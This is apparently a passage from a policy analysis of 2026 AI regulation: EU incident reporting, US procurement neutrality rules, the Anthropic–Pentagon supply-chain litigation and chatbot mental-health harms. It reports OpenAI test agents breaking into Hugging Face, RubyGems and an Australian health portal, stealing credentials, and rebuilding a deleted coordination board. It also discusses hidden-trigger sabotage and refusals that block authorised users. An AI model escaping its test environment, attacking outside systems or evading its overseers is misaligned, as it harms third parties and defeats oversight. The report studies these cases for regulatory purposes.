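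According to HSF Kramer, OpenAI has said it learned of the problem only after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. If so, the Code's five-day deadline could not have expired before 21 July, the day OpenAI told the public. The reporting duty already applied, although the AI Office could not yet impose fines.

### Whether the Act covers an unreleased model

One of the two models in the breach had not been released. On a literal reading, OpenAI had no duty to report what that model did, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Article 55 applies to companies that put models on the market. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, published by the think tank cep, Küsters therefore concludes that the breach probably fell outside the reporting rules.

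The exemption does not cover real-world testing. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and lawyers disagree about how this limit applies when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. OpenAI could argue that it never decided to test its agents on Hugging Face. The Commission could answer that the agents were acting on a real company's servers, whatever OpenAI had planned.

A purposive reading, which interprets a law according to its aims, gives the Commission a stronger case. The Commission considers that a model's life begins with its main training run, and that the provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout that life. A provider may also have to notify the Commission, before training is complete, that a model will pass the computation threshold. It would be odd if the law required Larkfield to notify the Commission about an unfinished model but not to report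 that the model had broken into a hospital.

The reason for the exemption also supports this reading. Legislators can reasonably exempt laboratory tests when any harm stays in the laboratory, but a model that attacks an outside company causes harm beyond it. Reporting the attack need not interfere with legitimate research.

But a sensible aim is not a clear enough legal basis for a fine. A company should be able to work out its duties from the Act's text, and the Commission's guidelines cannot override an exemption in the Act. If a company trained a model only for research, never released it and never relied on it to provide a service, the literal reading would probably prevail.

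The case is different if the internal model is a later version of one already for sale. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same main training run as a single model. If Larkfield released Wren in April and gave an internal copy more training in June, the Commission would regard both versions as Wren. A break-in by the June version would involve a model on the market, even though no customer had used that version.

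### Why the released model mattered

The AI Office had a simpler argument for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, because it did not need to show that the Act covers unreleased models. DIGITAL SME, which represents small technology firms in Europe, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was a released product available in the EU, so OpenAI had duties to secure it and report serious incidents involving it.

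OpenAI had turned off some of the model's usual safeguards for the test, but this would not help it much because, under the Code's glossary, versions with different safeguards can still be the same model. OpenAI has said that the unreleased model was chiefly responsible, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. But Measure 9.3 covers both direct and indirect involvement, so it does not require the released model to have done most of the damage.

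If OpenAI had run the same test with only the unreleased model, Hugging Face would have suffered much the same attack, but the duty to report it would have been far less certain. A model's release status is a poor basis for deciding which incidents regulators hear about, because companies often test their most dangerous models before release and with fewer safeguards.

Küsters compares the problem with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents involving test flights as well as certified aircraft. He wants the Commission to use the Code, guidance or a separate mechanism to clarify how companies should report incidents from tests before release. Any of these would help companies that want to comply, but the EU may have to amend the Act to bind those that don't.

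### RubyGems and the Australian health portal

OpenAI has handled other incidents differently. After an attack, RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts for four days from 12 May 2026 and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI was testing the agents responsible, according to Reuters' *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026).

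Outside researchers connected the attack to OpenAI in September. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) describes their evidence. Many of the packages had "oai" in their names or author details, and they used the same tricks as agents that OpenAI had already acknowledged. Many collected public data from British government websites. Some also tried to steal access keys through a flaw that RubyGems fixed more than two months later, though it isn't clear whether they succeeded.

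OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems, but said they were doing "harmless tasks" and gathering public information. It could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (18 September).

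Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian breach from emails and messages that the government released in November. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was doing ordinary research on medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records or personal information.

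By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented a breach of an Australian Medicare portal by an OpenAI agent, and it wrote to the Australian agency on 10 September. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the public learned of the breach later that month, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) described the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

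| Incident in 2026 | Model involved | Known effects | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | one released, one unreleased | agents collected passwords and keys and entered several systems | yes |
| RubyGems, May | agents under test | four-day freeze on new accounts, more than 500 malicious files | no formal report by 18 September |
| Australian portal, June | internal agent without usual safeguards | agent read non-public files | OpenAI does not appear to have said |

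Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly, since the Hugging Face incident seems to be the most serious of its known incidents. That is plausible, but OpenAI may also believe that the Act doesn't cover agents under test, or it may not have known for months that its agents had attacked RubyGems. The first explanation would call for a clearer threshold, the second for a wider scope and the third for better monitoring.

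The Australian case also raises the question of whether the definition covers damage outside Europe. The definition doesn't say where a death or property damage must occur, and an attack in Australia is good evidence of what the same model could do in Europe. If the Act covered this agent and the breach was serious enough, the Code's five-day deadline would have expired by 17 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI wrote to Australia.

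It can be unclear even whether an incident was reported. In spring 2026 OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki and exchanged messages on it, making about 18,000 posts. TNW wrote that the Commission had confirmed receiving a report on this incident, while Euractiv later wrote that OpenAI had not reported it. Both articles refer to the Commission's warning that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", so one of the outlets may have misunderstood which incident the Commission meant. The AI Office could prevent such confusion by publishing a list of the incidents reported to it, without the confidential details.

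### Near misses and protection for firms that report

Under the Code, a company must include patterns of near misses in its reports when they seem connected to a serious incident, but it does not have to report a near miss on its own.

OpenAI had a warning of this kind before the Hugging Face breach. According to Küsters' account of a talk by two OpenAI employees, the company found the agents' message board, deleted the messages and fixed the flaws that had allowed it. A model that was still running rebuilt the board within two days, and the agents eventually reached Hugging Face.

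Under the Commission's reading, OpenAI might have had to report the first escape as a cybersecurity breach if it was serious enough and the Act covered the models. Otherwise it was only a near miss. A report due in five days might have come too late to help Hugging Face, but it could have given the AI Office a reason to ask other developers to check their test environments.

The Commission has tried to make reporting less risky for companies. In November 2025 it published a reporting template, and it says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this to the approach in data-protection law. In its guidelines, the Commission also promises to protect trade secrets and says that following the Code may count in a company's favour when it sets a fine.

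This does not make a company immune, because a detailed report could show that it had ignored its own security rules, and the Commission could still investigate. Arnold and Llerena warn that when reporting is voluntary, the companies that share the most receive more scrutiny than those that share little. The same could happen under the Act as long as companies can plausibly disagree about what they have to report.

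The deadlines also give companies an incentive to monitor their agents less carefully. They begin only when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a company that monitors carelessly will have fewer incidents to report. The Code tries to counter this by requiring each company to fund its tracking properly and to check police and media reports, research papers and social media. Each company must also tell outsiders how to report an incident to the company or to the AI Office.

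OpenAI found the Australian breach by reviewing billions of past test and training runs. Without that review, the Code's five-day deadline would not have begun, and Australia might still not know about the flaw in its portal.

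## What government buyers require

A government that buys AI can write its own definition of an acceptable model into its contracts, and end a contract if the model falls short. The EU, by contrast, needed legislation before it could require companies to report a breach.

Such a rule has more force the more a developer wants the government as a customer. Larkfield, the invented developer, could also build a separate government version of its model Wren and leave the public version unchanged. But training and testing two versions costs more than one, so a condition meant for federal offices may change the Wren that everyone uses.

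President Trump chose to address political bias in AI through government purchasing rather than regulation. In his July 2025 order on "woke AI", he wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models" in the private market, but that as a buyer it had an obligation to avoid models that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas" (quoted in Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025).

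### Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality

Executive Order 14319 covers large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Agencies may buy only LLMs that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles".

The first requirement, truth-seeking, means that a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second is ideological neutrality. ETO AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* summarises this rule as requiring that a model be a nonpartisan tool and that its developer not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments into its outputs. Such judgments are allowed if the user asks for them or can readily see them.

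Some cases are easy to classify. An image generator fails on historical accuracy if it draws America's founders as people of another race, which is one of the order's examples. Wren can write a stump speech attacking the other party if a speechwriter asks for one, because the user requested partisan text.

The word "intentionally" makes other cases harder to judge. Suppose Wren describes one party's tax plan more warmly than the other's. If Larkfield instructed it to, Larkfield has broken the second principle. If the difference came from newspapers in Wren's training data, Larkfield may not have encoded it intentionally. A test of Wren's answers would give the same result in both cases, so an agency would need to read Larkfield's instructions to the model and its training guidelines to tell them apart.

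The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) is not itself neutral about ideologies. It calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) one of the most "pervasive and destructive" of them, and says that in AI, DEI includes suppressing or distorting facts. The order gives no example of bias from the political right.

A vendor can show it is open about any ideological judgments by disclosing its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), specifications or evaluations. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke the principles and did not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the vendor must pay for the model's removal. The order allows exceptions for national security systems.

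### What vendors have to hand over

Federal agencies already had a general memo on buying AI, M-25-22, which the White House (2025) announced in April 2025 alongside the memo that created the category of high-impact AI. M-25-22 mostly protects the government as a customer. Contracts must bar vendors from using the government's non-public data to train commercial models without consent, and must make it practical for an agency to switch suppliers.

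The evidence that M-25-22 requires depends on how an agency will use the product. If Marlow, a fictional company, sold its hiring tool Shortlist to a federal agency, it would have to give the agency enough information and access to carry out the testing and impact assessment required for high-impact AI. The agency would need much less for a tool that reformats documents.

OMB, the White House budget office, turned the neutrality order into purchasing rules on 11 December 2025, in a memo numbered M-26-04. Its director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, set out what agencies must ask for. The minimum is four items:

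- an acceptable use policy
- a system card or a similar document about the model or its data
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

An agency that wants more information can ask how the developer trained the model, what its system prompt and filters do, how it scored on bias evaluations, and what a reseller has changed. The memo discourages agencies from demanding a model's weights.

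The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reported that vendors would have to measure and disclose political bias. The OMB memo prescribes no set of questions or passing score, so vendors have wide freedom in how they do this. If Larkfield tested Wren on 40 topics and left out abortion and immigration, the agency could object, but the memo does not specify which topics to use. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

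Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their purchasing policies. According to Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, the rules exclude some LLMs, including those that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. For example, if a company building federal offices used an LLM to draft its staff newsletter, the rules wouldn't require anyone to test it for bias because of that use.

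The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the government's main purchasing catalogue, proposed a tougher contract clause in March 2026. Under the draft, vendors would have to license their AI for any lawful government purpose, and the AI could not refuse a task because of the vendor's own discretionary policies. Vendors would also have to disclose which AI systems they used and whether any model had been modified to comply with non-federal rules. If Larkfield had retrained Wren to satisfy the EU's Code of Practice, Larkfield might have to disclose that to the GSA.

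The clause shifts attention from bias to refusals. A developer can remove a partisan instruction from a system prompt without giving up any safety measure, but many safety measures are refusals.

### Two tests of political bias

OpenAI and Anthropic each published an evaluation of political bias in late 2025, a few weeks before the OMB memo. Neither announcement mentioned the neutrality order. OpenAI presented its evaluation as a check on its published rules for model behaviour, which call for objectivity by default. Anthropic said it wanted people across the political spectrum to find Claude trustworthy.

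OpenAI's test, from October, used about 500 questions on 100 topics. The wording ranged from neutral to strongly liberal and strongly conservative, so that the test would show whether a loaded question pulled the model off balance. Another OpenAI model graded each answer between 0 and 1, where 0 is best, on five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- echoing and amplifying the user's political language
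- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side where several are legitimate
- refusing to engage without good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. The models stayed close to objective on neutral questions but showed more bias on emotionally charged ones. Strongly liberal questions produced more bias than strongly conservative ones.

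OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias. The rate among political answers would be higher, because most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in a hundred were about politics, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones.

Anthropic's November test compared a model's answers to paired requests, such as arguing for the Democrats' approach to healthcare and then for the Republicans'. The test contained 1,350 pairs across 150 topics and nine kinds of task, such as essays and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers in each pair were equally detailed and well argued, and whether the model complied equally with both requests.

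| Model | Pairs judged even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 66% |

Differences of a point or two among the top four mean little. An obvious weakness is that Anthropic had a Claude model grade the company's own products, though it checked a sample with other graders and found that GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet in roughly nine out of ten cases. Anthropic also published the test so that others could run it. It has since reported results from the test in its system cards, starting with the one for Claude Opus 4.5 later that November, and the scores have stayed in the mid-90s or above.

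The two tests measure different things. If Wren curtly dismissed every political question, its paired answers would be equally poor, so it could score well on even-handedness, but OpenAI's graders would mark down each answer for dismissing the user. An agency could not determine which of two models was more neutral by comparing one model's score from OpenAI with the other's from Anthropic.

### Whether anyone can measure neutrality

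Agencies have a strong practical reason to test models they use on political material. Suppose officials ask Wren to summarise 10,000 public comments on a proposed gun rule, and it gives supporters three paragraphs and opponents one line. The officials may never read the comments themselves, so a lopsided summary could affect the rule. Testers could swap the two sides' positions, keep everything else the same, and see whether supporters still get more space, without having to decide who is right about guns.

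The main objection is that someone still has to make political choices before such a test can start: which topics to include, which positions make a fair pair, and when the evidence is so one-sided that equal treatment would mislead. For example, a good model should not write equally convincing essays for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism. Truth-seeking and even-handedness conflict on that topic, and the test designer has to choose between them.

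The Brennan Center (2025), a legal think tank, objects to letting agencies make these choices. It argues that the order tells agencies to withhold contracts from companies that don't meet their own definitions of truth-seeking and neutrality, and that this will promote censorship and make AI less reliable. If Wren accurately reported research on racial discrimination in hiring, an official might class the answer as DEI. Larkfield could then find it safer to make Wren vague on the whole subject, which would also break the first principle.

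Asking the public is one way to take the choice away from both officials and developers. In a 2025 study, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats saw most of the models as leaning left, and they saw less slant when the researchers had told the models to be neutral. This is useful evidence of how people perceive the models, but it cannot show whether an answer is accurate, because a true statement may look slanted to someone who dislikes it.

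These objections apply more to a single official neutrality score than to testing itself. An agency can reasonably ask whether a model refuses one party's requests more often than the other's, since that requires only a count and a list of requests that critics can inspect. Certifying a model as "neutral" in general would be much harder to justify. OMB's loose requirements avoid imposing one official view of balance, but they also leave agencies with results they can't compare.

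### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The neutrality rules concern judgments that a developer builds in for ideological reasons. The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, has also objected to limits that a developer set for safety.

The department had been buying Claude for some time without treating those limits as a danger. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The department's security agency cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 the company won an agreement worth up to $200 million. The military's version, Claude Gov, already had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. Claude Gov users could analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations.

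In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new Department of War platform, officials told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put similar wording in all its contracts for AI services.

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and attack it without a human decision. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous attacks, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes possible things that existing law "was not written to address".

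Evaluators could test the first argument by showing Claude thousands of simulated scenes, counting how often it mistook a civilian vehicle for a military one, and comparing that rate with the rate for trained soldiers. No evaluation can decide whether surveillance law is adequate, because that is a question about what the government should be allowed to do.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department's other vendors had never raised them and would never hold "veto power" over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

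Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded in court that this ban had no basis in statute.

*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the department's position. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to the uncertainty created when the maker of a "mission-critical" system keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander who relies on Claude to plan an evacuation needs to know beforehand that it will work, and will care little whether the vendor had good reasons for a restriction.

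Anthropic answered that the department could buy another product. Its lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals judges that the law required Hegseth to look for milder measures first, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the department to another supplier.

### Two statutes and three readings

Hegseth relied on two statutes that define "supply chain risk" differently. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, and the courts reached opposite results.

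| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What it protects | national security systems | information technology that agencies buy |
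| Court | federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the department, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that § 3252 covers "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". Under that reading, a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking awkward questions or bargaining stubbornly. Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism.

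Much of the ruling concerns how little evidence the department had. Its whole rationale was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence under the department's regulations. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. The government backed away from this claim in court after Anthropic showed that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has it.

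Some of the government's conduct also seemed inconsistent with a fear of sabotage. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract. Officials later discussed using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, for sensitive work.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit considered § 4713, which comes from a 2018 act on federal purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found ample support for the department's conclusion that continued use of Claude posed a risk under that act. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the department unsure that Claude would perform "as needed and intended".

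The majority did not think the law required bad intent. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority read "manipulate" as meaning to arrange, operate or control something skilfully, and "deny" as declining to grant or allow. What mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also rejected the First Amendment claim, because it thought the department had acted on Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term, not on the company's opinions about regulation.

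Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She concluded that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She wrote that the majority's definition makes a contractor a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction the department finds unreasonable.

The difference in wording partly explains the conflict between the courts. "Any person" is wider than "an adversary", so a company outside § 3252 could still fall within § 4713. Before the appeals ruling, the government had similarly told the D.C. Circuit that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

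The wording doesn't settle what "manipulate" means. The word follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and judges often interpret the last item in a list by the items before it. If the word only means skilful control, every developer manipulates its own product, and almost any refusal denies the user a function. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise objects that the court relied on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat. The majority's best reply is that soldiers who lose a system mid-operation are in the same danger whether or not the supplier meant them harm.

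On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, with the request still undecided, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to hear the case. The full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

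The California case may also continue. Anthropic (2026) noted in its Washington brief that an appeal against Lin's preliminary order reached the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, in April. Axios expected the government to appeal against the August ruling as well (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Unless the D.C. Circuit reverses its decision, the § 4713 designation stands, and the department can keep Claude out of its contracts and subcontracted work done for it.

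### Safety limits and the department's own tests

The majority's ruling allows the department to treat a developer's safety limit as a security risk, even if the developer has announced the limit openly and means no harm. It doesn't oblige any developer to remove a limit. Other agency heads have the same power under § 4713. They must first decide in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available, but courts defer heavily to them on such questions.

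Suppose Larkfield has trained Wren to refuse to select human targets without a person's approval. Larkfield could remove the refusal from a military version and keep it in the public one. It could keep the refusal in every version and risk losing defence work, including indirect sales through contractors that build Wren into their own products. Or it could remove the refusal from every version, which would be cheapest if it maintains only one. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling makes it riskier for commercial firms to work with the national security sector at all.

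A developer may also become more careful about what it writes down. The OMB memo requires civilian agencies to collect four documents, including an acceptable use policy, as evidence that a vendor is open about its product. In the defence dispute, the restrictions in such a policy became the grounds for excluding Anthropic, whereas a company with a vague policy might have attracted less attention.

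The department and a safety regulator could score the same test in opposite ways. If Wren refused 300 out of 1,000 requests involving weapons, the EU's AI Office might ask why it answered the other 700. A military tester who considered all 1,000 requests lawful would record 300 failures. Both measurements would be sound, because the regulator is checking for misuse by strangers and the military tester is checking whether the model is reliable for authorised users. The developer could satisfy both with two versions that refuse different requests, as long as it tests each version separately.

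The department already has a way to find unwanted refusals. Before it puts a new Claude model into service, its staff and outside cloud companies test the model's security and run their own evaluations, without Anthropic's supervision. They use prompts that imitate real work and compare the model's answers with human answers and a baseline. The model then stays unchanged until a new one, tested the same way, replaces it. Judge Lin observed that the department never explained in its record why such tests would miss the hidden biases or gradual "drift" that Michael feared.

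Developers can also fix refusals that testers find. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to provide a suitable version.

Tests do much less to address the other half of the department's worry. The ban on using Claude Gov for mass surveillance or autonomous killing was purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see what the department asked the model to do. Even if Claude had passed every evaluation, the two sides could still have ended up in court over whether the contract allowed a particular operation, a dispute that only a clearer contract could prevent.

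Testers also can't fully rule out sabotage, since a model with a hidden trigger could answer thousands of ordinary prompts normally. This would be a reason for the department to inspect how suppliers train their models and who can change the files before delivery. It doesn't justify singling out Anthropic, because the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model.

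### Buyers in California and Europe

California is using its purchasing power to seek almost the opposite of what Washington wants. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-5-26 on 30 March 2026, four days after Lin first blocked one of the Pentagon's designations. The order gave state agencies 120 days to recommend new certifications in which AI vendors would describe their safeguards against illegal content (such as child sexual abuse images), harmful bias, and civil rights violations, including unlawful discrimination and surveillance.

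The evidence would therefore be an account of a company's policies, and the order itself does not prescribe a test. A vendor could still find it awkward to satisfy both governments. If Larkfield stopped Wren from ranking women's CVs below men's, it could present the change to California as protection against harmful bias. A federal official hostile to DEI might see the change as an ideological judgment, although Larkfield could reply that it made Wren's rankings more accurate. A limit on surveillance would count in Larkfield's favour with California but might lead the Pentagon to disqualify it.

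Newsom's order also directs California's chief information security officer to independently review any supply chain designation the federal government applies to a company. If the officer finds the designation improper, state departments can keep buying from the company, although California can't overturn the designation itself.

European public buyers can use a more detailed tool, the EU's model contractual clauses for AI, which a network of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025. The clauses are optional and come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other AI. Under the full version, the supplier takes on much the same duties as the AI Act sets for high-risk systems, and the buyer can have the supplier audited.

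A contract can take effect sooner than the Act. A city that bought Shortlist in 2026 could use the clauses to make Marlow test it for accuracy and bias before delivery, more than a year before the Act requires those tests.

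## Failures that the definitions leave out

Government buyers can demand almost any test, but they mostly ask about their own uses. Legislators have concentrated on disasters and on decisions such as hiring. Several other kinds of failure get little attention from either group.

The table compares six of them with the main definitions. "Arguable" means that a regulator and a developer's lawyers could reasonably disagree.

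| Failure | State catastrophic risk | EU systemic risk | High-risk or high-impact use | Federal purchasing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots that flatter users, reinforce delusions or encourage self-harm | outside | arguable | outside | arguable |
| Harm that builds up over many small incidents | outside | arguable | covered for listed uses | outside |
| Bias in a general-purpose model | outside | arguable | arguable | covered if political |
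| Unsafe behaviour by teams of AI agents | arguable | arguable | covered for listed uses | outside |
| AI that automates AI research | outside | covered | outside | outside |
| Dangerous models below the computation thresholds | outside | arguable | outside | outside |

### Flattery, delusions and self-harm

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their state courts, accusing it of violating consumer-protection laws (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities.

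The states also argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT flattering and agreeable to win users' trust, and that it abuses this trust by reinforcing delusions and helping people plan attacks, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states still have to prove these claims. Florida had already sued in June and British Columbia in September.

OpenAI answered that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". It also said that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. That average is weak evidence about the users in the complaints. If 99 teenagers spent ten minutes a day on ChatGPT and one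 spent six hours, the average would still be under 14 minutes.

Like the sixty deaths in the earlier example, these harms don't come from one incident, so they fall outside the state definitions of catastrophic risk. In the EU, a provider could argue that the harms aren't specific to advanced models. An ordinary consumer chatbot is neither a listed high-risk use nor a federal agency's own AI.

The federal purchasing rules come closer to covering these failures. If a user asks Wren, a model from the invented company Larkfield, whether his neighbours are broadcasting his thoughts, and Wren agrees that they are, an agency could complain under the truth-seeking principle that the model answered a factual question untruthfully. But a model could still discourage a teenager from talking to her parents without saying anything false.

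### What companion-chatbot laws require

California addresses part of the problem in a separate law, SB 243, enacted in October 2025, which covers any "companion chatbot". AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) defines this as a system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. The law exempts simple voice assistants, video-game characters that can discuss only the game, and bots used only for purposes such as customer service.

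The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so Larkfield couldn't avoid it just by advertising Wren as an office assistant. If Wren remembers its users and talks to them about their divorces, it probably meets the definition. The law has no computation threshold and no minimum number of victims.

An operator must tell users that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could be misled. It may not let the chatbot talk to users without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish the details. For users it knows are minors, the operator must by default remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation,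 whichever is greater.

None of these duties requires the operator to test how the model behaves. A protocol might rely on a filter that detects the word "suicide" and displays a phone number. Such a filter would miss a user who says he has lost his job and then asks which local bridges are highest. According to California Legislature staff, an earlier version of the bill required regular audits by an independent third party. Amendments replaced the audits with self-reporting and exempted smart speakers and video games, and the staff noted that these changes cost the bill some of its support. The law also leaves out delusions, flattery and bad medical advice.

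### How developers test chatbots for these harms

Developers already test for more than SB 243 requires. In October 2025 OpenAI announced new tests for unhealthy emotional reliance and for conversations about mental health. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card*, ChatGPT's default model followed the company's policies in 27% of the mental-health cases in its August version and 93% in its October version. On emotional reliance, the score rose from 51% to 98%. OpenAI built the tests around cases its models handled badly, which partly explains the low August scores. Still, the August model was in public use, and no frontier-model law would have required OpenAI to look for the problem or disclose it.

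By September 2026 OpenAI was also testing its models with simulated users who keep pressing them throughout long conversations. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts every reply that breaks the company's policies, not just the final one. Flattery and delusions can develop gradually, so this is a better test than a single question. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and on six separate tests for users under 18.

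Anthropic publishes similar results, including unflattering ones. In June 2026 it reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It mostly dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat site, while it worked on training later models. A company that builds a companion app on the same model writes its own system prompt, so its users might not benefit from the change.

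### Many small harms

Chatbots can do a lot of harm in total even if each incident is small. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week, or 70,000 per 100 million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI cautions that such conversations are hard to detect and measure, and the figure doesn't measure whether ChatGPT made anyone ill. But if a chatbot made matters worse for one in a hundred of them, it would harm 700 people a week for every 100 million users.

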